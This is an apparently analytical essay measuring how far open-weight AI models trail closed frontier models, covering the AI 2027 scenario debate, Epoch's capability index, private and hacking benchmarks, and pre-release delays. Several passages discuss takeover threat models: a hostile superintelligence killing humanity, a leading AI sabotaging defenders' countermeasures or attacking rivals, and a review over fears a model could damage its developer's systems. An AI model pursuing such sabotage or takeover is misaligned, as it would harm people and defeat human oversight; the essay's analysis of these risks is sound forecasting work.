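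However, companies could release a model every month while AI made each month's improvement larger than the last. The release delay would be short, but a lag of a few months could still amount to years of progress at an ordinary pace. Barak's prediction about competition concerns only the length of the lag, so his prediction about the trend is the one that addresses whether a lag of the same length becomes more serious. Measurements from inside the companies are the best test of that prediction.

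Acceleration could also stop. The multiplier compares progress with what humans would achieve from the same starting point, so it doesn't remove diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. A follower with a constant lag would then close the gap, because it would still be improving after the leader had stopped. If this happened at superintelligence, the open models' disadvantage would be temporary, and its importance would depend on what the leader did in the meantime.

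### Whether being behind means not mattering

Open models could fall far behind and still be dangerous, as Andrew Dickson argues in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI*. A better model elsewhere doesn't reduce an open model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

Dickson takes an example from the slowdown ending, where in February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 can offer plans for making and releasing mirror life. Releasing these synthetic organisms, built from mirror-image molecules, would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. Dickson asks how a rogue AI with 2027 capabilities could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning in 2028.

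Open models are also available to people the scenario mostly leaves out. Dickson points out that North Korea or Iran might never train a frontier model, but could combine an open one with their existing military and hacking abilities. A slowdown at the leading companies might make this worse, because it would delay a superintelligence capable of policing everyone else.

Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is "so long that it means irrelevance". He argued that a minor lab would release an open equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, if at all, and that by then the economy and the military would be full of superintelligences. They would probably discover a terrorist group building a bioweapon and shut it down. If mirror life got out anyway, they would know how to stop it or at least protect people.

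Kokotajlo wasn't confident in this part either. When Dickson asked for research supporting the irrelevance claim, Kokotajlo pointed to the project's own forecasts and said the claim depends on takeoff speeds.

Kokotajlo gave a different answer for the years before the explosion. He said the open models of 2025–2027 wouldn't be good enough to make a supervirus on their own, and that few groups want one. He would worry much more if someone showed him, say, ten groups that wanted to build such a virus and lacked only the expertise that a language model could provide. Whether such groups exist is a more useful crux than the speed of takeoff, because we can look for them now.

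Dickson seems to be right that year-old capabilities remain dangerous unless something else defends against them. Kokotajlo replies that superintelligences would defend against them, but this works only if the intelligence explosion is fast and the superintelligences are on humanity's side. If takeoff lasts ten years, dangerous open models arrive long before the superintelligences do. If the superintelligences are hostile, as in the race ending, the open models don't matter much because the leading AI is a bigger threat than any terrorist.

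In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) challenges the idea that weaker AIs would be irrelevant and asks whether they could help people defend themselves. He objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, lamps that kill germs and sensors that detect new viruses.

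Buterin guesses that transmission of airborne diseases would fall by a factor of 4 with better air, 3 with immediate detection of infections, and 1.5 with stronger immune defences. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, which he gives as a range of 10 to 20. Even an imperfect defence might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, if an attack had a high chance of partly failing.

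Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up. He concludes that opposing open-weight AI becomes riskier, because spreading the technology helps to keep the gap small.

In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a repost of the essay, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with that conclusion about open source but thought the defenders would probably lose if they were six months behind. The stronger AI might think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an AI that was really on humanity's side. He doubted this would happen because he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

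Tom Davidson, who also models AI takeoff, replied that six months seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out an AI takeover would both take years. They disagree partly about whether to measure the lag in research progress or calendar time. In the calculation above, a six-month lag equals 31.5 ordinary months of research by the end of August 2027. But if a factory takes two years to build, a company that starts six months late finishes six months late, however much research the leader did in between.

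The race ending lends some support to Davidson's point. In that ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the AI doesn't kill humanity until mid-2030. If open models stayed one or two years behind, as Alexander assumes, there would be an open-weight superintelligence by the end of 2028 or 2029, before the attack. Alexander's premises therefore support his conclusion about the intelligence explosion itself, but they don't explain why open models wouldn't matter in the rest of the scenario.

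Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, answers that the point of no return comes around the end of 2027, when the AI already has the trust of the company and the government, so a rival arriving a year later would be too late. Kokotajlo, another co-author, told Dickson that in the race ending the leaders would realistically attack any rival that seriously threatened them. Both answers are plausible within the story, but they are claims about politics and force, and measuring the lag in months can't establish either.

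## Benchmark scores that combine many tests

The four-month lag in those calculations comes from benchmark scores. No single benchmark is enough to measure it, because models soon reach the top of the older tests and nobody has run every model on every newer one. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 requires combining tests, which Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How ECI puts models on one scale

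Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. Two models can be placed on it without having taken the same tests. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is better, and their other results then help show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. With hundreds of models, overlaps like this link all the tests. A model gets a higher ECI for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it.

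This sounds circular, but a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties at once by looking for the values that best fit the results. The method is called item response theory, and it was originally a way to compare students who had sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

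Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. Putting some ECI scores from May 2026 into the formula gives roughly these results:

| Model | ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 59% | 72% |
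| Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 62% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 66% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 75% | 95% |

These are predictions from the formula, not test results, but they show how big an ECI point is. The 1.85-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro amounts to only a few percentage points on either test.

Epoch sets the scale by arbitrarily fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. It scores a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, because results near the top or bottom of a test are weak evidence of how good a model is. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it also corrects for guessing, so a model that answers a multiple-choice test at random gets zero. Some results come from outside leaderboards and some from the developers. Epoch calculates the scores without using release dates, developers'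 names or computing power, so the lag isn't built into them.

### From scores to months

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated the four-month average for Epoch AI in May 2026. It covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, they did the following:

1. They took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day.
2. They found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
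3. They counted the days since that date.

They then averaged the 148 results. On this measure, the lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops.

The 5% rule from the o3 example defines "significantly better". An open-weight model has caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. For each refit, Epoch randomly drew a new set of benchmark results from the real set, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. This method, called a bootstrap, shows how much the scores depend on which results happened to be available.

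Each comparison takes both scores from the same refit. This matters because the errors in different models' scores are probably related. For example, a refit that stretches the top of the scale raises the scores of all the strong models together. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap widely even though one model scores higher in nearly every refit.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since one that loses 19 comparisons out of 20 still counts as level with the closed model. Noisier data also make the lag look shorter under this rule, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

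Epoch AI's estimate of six months, which required a strictly higher score, seems the better central estimate. The capability gap supports this. It averages 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the average gap corresponds to 6.9 months and the interval to about 6 to 9 months.

The strict rule is also easy to apply by hand to the scores that Epoch published with the estimate:

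| Best open-weight model | Days on which it was the best | First closed model with a higher score | Lag on the first and last day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | 1–26 January | o3, 16 April 2025 | 8.5 and 9.4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | 27 January–19 April | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 and 8.4 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 20 April–28 May | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 and 6.3 months |

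The strict lag averages 7.0 months over all 148 days, a month more than Epoch's own figure, and the published description of the method doesn't explain the difference. The same average for the capability gap is 8.2 points, which agrees with Epoch's 8. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the day chosen. Between 1 January and 28 May, the strict lag ranged from 5.0 to 9.4 months.

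### Kimi K2.6 as an example

The five-month lag for Kimi K2.6 depends on Gemini 3 Pro being the first closed model to pass it, and Epoch's full table confirms this. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.60, higher than any closed model released between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The closest are GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, at 150.21, and GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, at 149.71.

One could instead count from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the last frontier-leading model that Kimi K2.6 beat, which gives a lag of 6.4 months. The two answers differ because Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score by more than three points when Google released it, and Kimi K2.6 scored in the middle of that gap. Epoch counts from Gemini 3 Pro's later release date, which gives the shorter lag.

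The 5% rule could shorten the lag further. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in one refit out of 20, which seems likely for a difference of 1.85 points, the relevant date moves to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag becomes 4.3 months. If Kimi K2.6 also passed the test against GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19), the date moves to 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag becomes 2.4 months. The lag for a single model can therefore plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 months to more than six.

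Even some public models have no ECI, which adds to the uncertainty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, has none. If it was as good as Kimi K2.6, the lag was 8.6 months. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro four days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and that model also had no ECI in May. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the open-weight frontier was higher for the last five weeks of the period than Epoch's calculation assumes.

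### Whether the lag has grown

Emberson published an earlier estimate for Epoch AI in October 2025. It put the average lag between January 2023 and October 2025 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The new estimate is only weak evidence that open-weight models fell back by a month. Four months is well inside the October interval, and the method had changed. In October, Epoch averaged the lag over levels of capability, not over days. It could include a level only once an open-weight model had reached it, so a long wait did not affect the average until the wait was over. The daily method counts a wait while it is still going on, which could by itself make the lag look longer.

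The lag also varied widely around the three-month average. Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. But Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The points are hard to compare as well, because scores change whenever Epoch adds results and refits the index. o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October scores, but only 2.7 points below it in the May scores. The order of models can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of o3 in October and behind it in May. In October, gpt-oss-120b didn't have enough results for a score, but Epoch expected it to score higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In the May scores, gpt-oss-120b was 1.4 points lower.

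As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models included no newer estimate of the general lag, only later estimates for particular skills, such as cybersecurity. The four-month estimate therefore describes the lag in the first five months of 2026, and open-weight models may be closer or further behind now. Epoch has also replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian fit, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. Repeating the May calculation with the new scores might give a somewhat different lag even for the same dates.

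### A different index gives a different lag

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses version 4.1 of the index to calculate the lag for 23 open-weight models, each of which outscored every earlier open-weight model. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and the open-weight model matching it.

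In scores from 17 June 2026, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The shortest lag on record was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Sonnet 4.6. The longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

People disagree about whether these results match Epoch's. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the analysis with Epoch's ECI because its author finds the Artificial Analysis index rather crude. It reports that the two graphs diverge, but a commenter replied that Epoch's own research agrees closely with Artificial Analysis.

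The commenter is right about the headline numbers, but they agree partly by coincidence. yaroslavvb doesn't allow for noise and measures the lag only on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Under the same rule, the ECI lags in early 2026 are 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 and 5.0 for Kimi K2.6, around twice the 2.2 months that Artificial Analysis scores give for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Epoch's four months looks similar to the Artificial Analysis figures because the 5% rule shortens it.

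For individual models the choice of index can matter even more:

| Open-weight model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on ECI, by the same rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months, behind Claude 3 Opus | 3.4 months, behind o1-mini and o1-preview |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No ECI, but 5.2 months if it equals Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

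DeepSeek V3 scores 6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on ECI, while the Artificial Analysis index puts them at about the same level. A likely reason, according to yaroslavvb, is that version 4.1 of the index uses today's hard benchmarks. Models from 2023 and early 2024 get low scores on these, and their order near the bottom is noisy. For example, yaroslavvb removed one small model, Solar Mini, by hand because the index ranked it above open-weight models that were clearly stronger when it came out. ECI also includes older and easier tests, which are better at separating weak models, so its estimate of DeepSeek V3's lag is probably more accurate.

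DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is less clear. On ECI, Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the frontier had already passed Sonnet 4.6's level in November 2025. On the Artificial Analysis index, no closed model reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's score until Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in February 2026. A disagreement of about a point over which of these two closed models is better therefore changes the lag by three months. Neither index is obviously right, because models have different strengths and each index weights them differently. Someone worried about a particular danger would do better to look at tests of the relevant skill.

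### Models that nobody outside can test

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the gap. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Second, the estimate includes only models with enough public results for an ECI, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons".

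Adding benchmarks wouldn't solve the second problem. In the formula, a model's capability affects only that model's own test scores, so it can't be estimated without them. In Epoch's current Bayesian version, the estimate for a model without scores would stay at the starting assumption, which is that every capability in a very wide range is equally likely. A 42nd benchmark would add results for models that people can already test, and better statistics would narrow the intervals for those models.

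We also cannot infer what unreleased models are like from the public ones, because companies choose which models to release and may well hold back their best.

A model can get an ECI without being released. Meta never released Llama 2-34B, but Epoch's table lists it with a score of 104.33 because results for it were public. The table also lists an unreleased system from May 2026, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but without a score. To place the internal frontier on the scale, companies would have to publish at least four usable results for their best internal models and the dates those models first achieved them. A score published at release, like the one for o3, doesn't show when the company first had the capability.

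If the internal frontier also rises by 14 points a year, each month of release delay adds about 1.2 points to the gap between open-weight and internal models. With a four-month delay, open-weight models that are 8 points behind the best public models would be almost 13 points behind the best internal ones. The four-month delay is an assumption that can't be checked using benchmark scores for released models.

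## Private tests and tests of single skills

Many of the tests in indexes like ECI are public, so developers can train their models for them. Other estimates come from private tests, whose questions developers shouldn't have seen, or from tests of a single skill such as hacking. Both kinds of test mostly give lags longer than ECI's four months. But the estimates vary a lot. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, they range from two months to about eight.

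### Seventeen benchmarks

The forum post *How far behind are open models* measures the lag separately on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For most of them, it sets a threshold at every 5 percentage points, identifies the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each threshold, and counts the months between the two.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it passed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed several of the same thresholds, so each of those counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The full analysis has about 110 of these data points.

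The best open-weight models of early 2026 were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have grown since.

This method tends to give longer lags than asking which closed model a new open-weight model matches. The new model gets a data point for every threshold between the old open-weight record and its own score, and closed models usually passed the lowest of these long before. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% in a US government test on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The researchers left this score out because the test settings differed from those for other models, but they agreed with a reader that it would have given a lag of five months at the thresholds that closed models first passed in November 2025, and about nine months at those that xAI's Grok 4 had passed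 in July. However, the same method is used for public and private benchmarks, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Why private tests give longer lags

The authors think that open-weight developers leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to do well on the tests, or both. The authors also suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because the large closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. They call this speculation.

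WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, is one of the cleaner private tests, since one person runs every model on it in the same way. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of its results, found that no open-weight model, including DeepSeek-R1, had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on these problems 11 months after o1-preview came out. Open-weight models matched the same advance in 4.3 months on some other benchmarks.

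Some of the difference may come from how people run the tests. The authors of the 17-benchmark study describe several problems:

- Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through third-party hosts. These hosts sometimes have bugs that make a model slightly worse, which would lengthen the lag, especially on private tests.
- No benchmark covers every model. A missing open-weight model can make the lag look too long, and a missing closed model can make it look too short. The authors had Claude Opus 4.7 reject data points where a missing model would probably have made a big difference, then overruled it in several cases where they thought it was too strict.
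- The first model to pass a threshold has often been a bit lucky. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at an early lucky result.
- Some private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems. Closed companies also receive the ARC puzzles through their own servers during testing. Either could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the lag.

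Most of these biases make the lag on private tests look longer, so 8–10 months may be somewhat too high. A bias on one public test, Humanity's Last Exam, makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI's data for that test included almost no Chinese open-weight models, so five were added by hand, and every open-weight data point relies on developers' own figures.

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, provided a check on the hosting problem by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it had set up itself. To make sure the model was running properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. It still found a lag of about eight months, with V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus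 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them. It combined the results using a simpler version of the method behind ECI, giving equal weight to five fields. On the resulting scale, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task are about three times V4 Pro's, and GPT-5.5's are more than ten times V4 Pro's.

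The individual scores suggest that secrecy isn't the only reason private tests give longer lags:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
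| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | No score given | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics, but well behind it on the two private tests. This fits the idea that open-weight developers train for public tests, although V4 Pro is also 14 points behind on the hacking test, which is public.

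GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same pattern of scores as V4 Pro. V4 Pro keeps up with it on PortBench, but should fall behind if the only problem were that DeepSeek had trained on public questions. One explanation is that OpenAI also trained its small model heavily for public tests. Another is that the science and mathematics tests are now too easy to separate these models, while long tasks that require tools still show large differences. In that case, private tests may give longer lags partly because they are harder. We can't tell from CAISI's scores which explanation is right, and both could be.

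An older CAISI evaluation shows a similar split between skills. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that month. The model beat GPT-5, then three months old, on problems from a math competition, but it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May, on both hacking tests and the software test. CAISI didn't estimate a lag in months.

CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, because the American government's AI plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, as NIST explained when it published the first of these evaluations. This lag is nearly the same as the open-weight lag when the best open-weight model is Chinese, but on some tests it isn't. On Cybench, one of the hacking tests from November 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% and China's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%.

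### Hacking

Governments have tested hacking more closely than most skills because it can be misused. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two leading open-weight models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

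One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to those for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months.

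The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the exercise AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack the knowledge to do the next step or because they plan badly over long tasks. It also considers these exercises weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

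DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking at the time. V4 Pro's lag on this exercise was therefore at least about seven months, so AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro.

AISI's finding that the lag has shrunk and the 17-benchmark study's finding that it has grown since January 2025 can both be true. AISI's older figure of 6 to 10 months covers much of the period when open-weight models were doing best on general benchmarks, so they were probably further behind at hacking than at most other things in 2025 and have caught up since.

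In a separate test of hacking, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, four months behind. Across all fields, CAISI found the model about as good as GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored 42%, far below Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models:

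| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Four public closed models had already finished it, the best of them in seven of ten. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the institutes published their results, between 16 July, when Moonshot launched the model as a service, and 27 July, the date by which it planned to publish the weights.

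In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a version of ECI for hacking and found that a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been 6–7 months earlier. This looks like a longer lag than AISI's four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the two estimates may count back from different dates. AISI counted back from the open-weight model's release. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with the best closed models of 6–7 months ago.

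Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. If Epoch counted from October, the lag was probably closer to five months when the weights came out.

Open-weight models were about as far behind in visual reasoning, a very different skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test that uses 60 photos of people's progress in building IKEA furniture. The best score on this test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large difference in ability.

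General scores still give shorter lags for some models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the open-weight models in the hacking tests, so some of the difference may be real progress.

### The tests matter more than the comparison models

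DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are useful for separating the causes of disagreement, because several groups have estimated the lag of each. For a given model the release date is the same in every row, so the estimates differ only because the tests match it with different closed models:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks the developer reported | 2 months (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) | No lag given |
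| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| CAISI, hacking | No lag given | 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI, all fields | 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | About 7 months or more (below Sonnet 4.5) | Just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) |

The measured lag varies by about six months for V4 Pro and more than three months for GLM-5.2, depending on the test. Who runs the test seems to matter less, since AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

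The rule for choosing a comparison model can also affect the measured lag, though usually less than the choice of test does. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro's lag is five months at the highest thresholds it passed and about nine at the lowest. On ECI, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind the first closed model to beat it, but 9.4 months behind o3, the last frontier model it overtook. In these examples, changing the rule shifts the lag by up to about four months. This shift can't just be added to the effect of the test, because the rule matters more on some tests than on others.

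Whether the comparison includes restricted models has hardly mattered so far. Every closed model in the table was public when the evaluators compared them. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also has results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. But the backward-looking lag depends on when closed models first reached GLM-5.2's level, and adding a much better model doesn't change that date.

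CAISI ran its capability tests of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on, so the best hacking ability they can use may be lower than these scores suggest.

A restricted model affects the backward-looking lag once an open-weight model gets close to its level, and GLM-5.3 may be the first open-weight model to do so in hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Five months is only a rough estimate of how long open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview, because Anthropic competes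 with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and the two models may not be equally good at building attacks.

If GLM-5.3 has instead only reached the level just below Mythos Preview, it makes little difference whether Epoch's estimate counts restricted models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI considers a similarly large jump in hacking ability. Leaving Mythos Preview out would therefore change the lag by less than a month. But the total lag also includes however long Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

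## How long developers hold models before release

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff got a first early version on 24 February. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building attacks, the total lag for that skill was about six and a half months, rather than the five months counted from the announcement.

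Dates like 24 February are rare. For most models, outsiders know only the release date and perhaps the day a testing group got a copy. Recorded delays range from under two weeks to six months or more. Most of the short ones are minimums, so the true delay may have been longer, and outsiders usually have no dates at all for models that were never released.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

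Anthropic could tell early in training that Mythos Preview would probably be very capable. Worried that a misbehaving model could damage its own systems, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. It had never done this before, and the early version passed. At that point, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had been out for only 19 days.

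In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. On 7 April, Anthropic instead offered it to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

The public got a different model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 also has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects, and for hacking they hand the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. (Customers lost access within days because of American export controls, and got it back in July.)

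Fable 5 does about as well as Mythos 5 wherever the classifiers don't step in, and Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had ever trained. So by 9 June customers had something at least as good as Mythos Preview for most work, but for hacking they had only Opus 4.8. That changed partly on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, any customer can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers still block riskier requests. The release delay for what Mythos Preview could do therefore depends on the skill:

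| Skill | First public Anthropic model about as good as Mythos Preview | Time since 24 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most general work | Fable 5, 9 June | 3.4 months |
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Fable 5.1, 1 September, or an earlier model | At most 6.2 months |
| Turning vulnerabilities into working attacks | None by 1 September | More than 6.2 months |

Another company may have released a model comparable to Mythos Preview sooner. For general work, the obvious candidate is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, which would cut the 3.4 months to 1.9 if it counts. It is a weaker candidate for building attacks, because Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench.

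### The documented dates

For other recent models, the best evidence is often the date on which outside testers got access. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain some mistakes. The table combines several of these dates with dates that Anthropic and OpenAI themselves have given.

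| Model | Existed inside the company | Access for selected outsiders | First announcement | Public release | Delay before public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | By about September 2022 | Recruitment of testers began in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 6 months or more |
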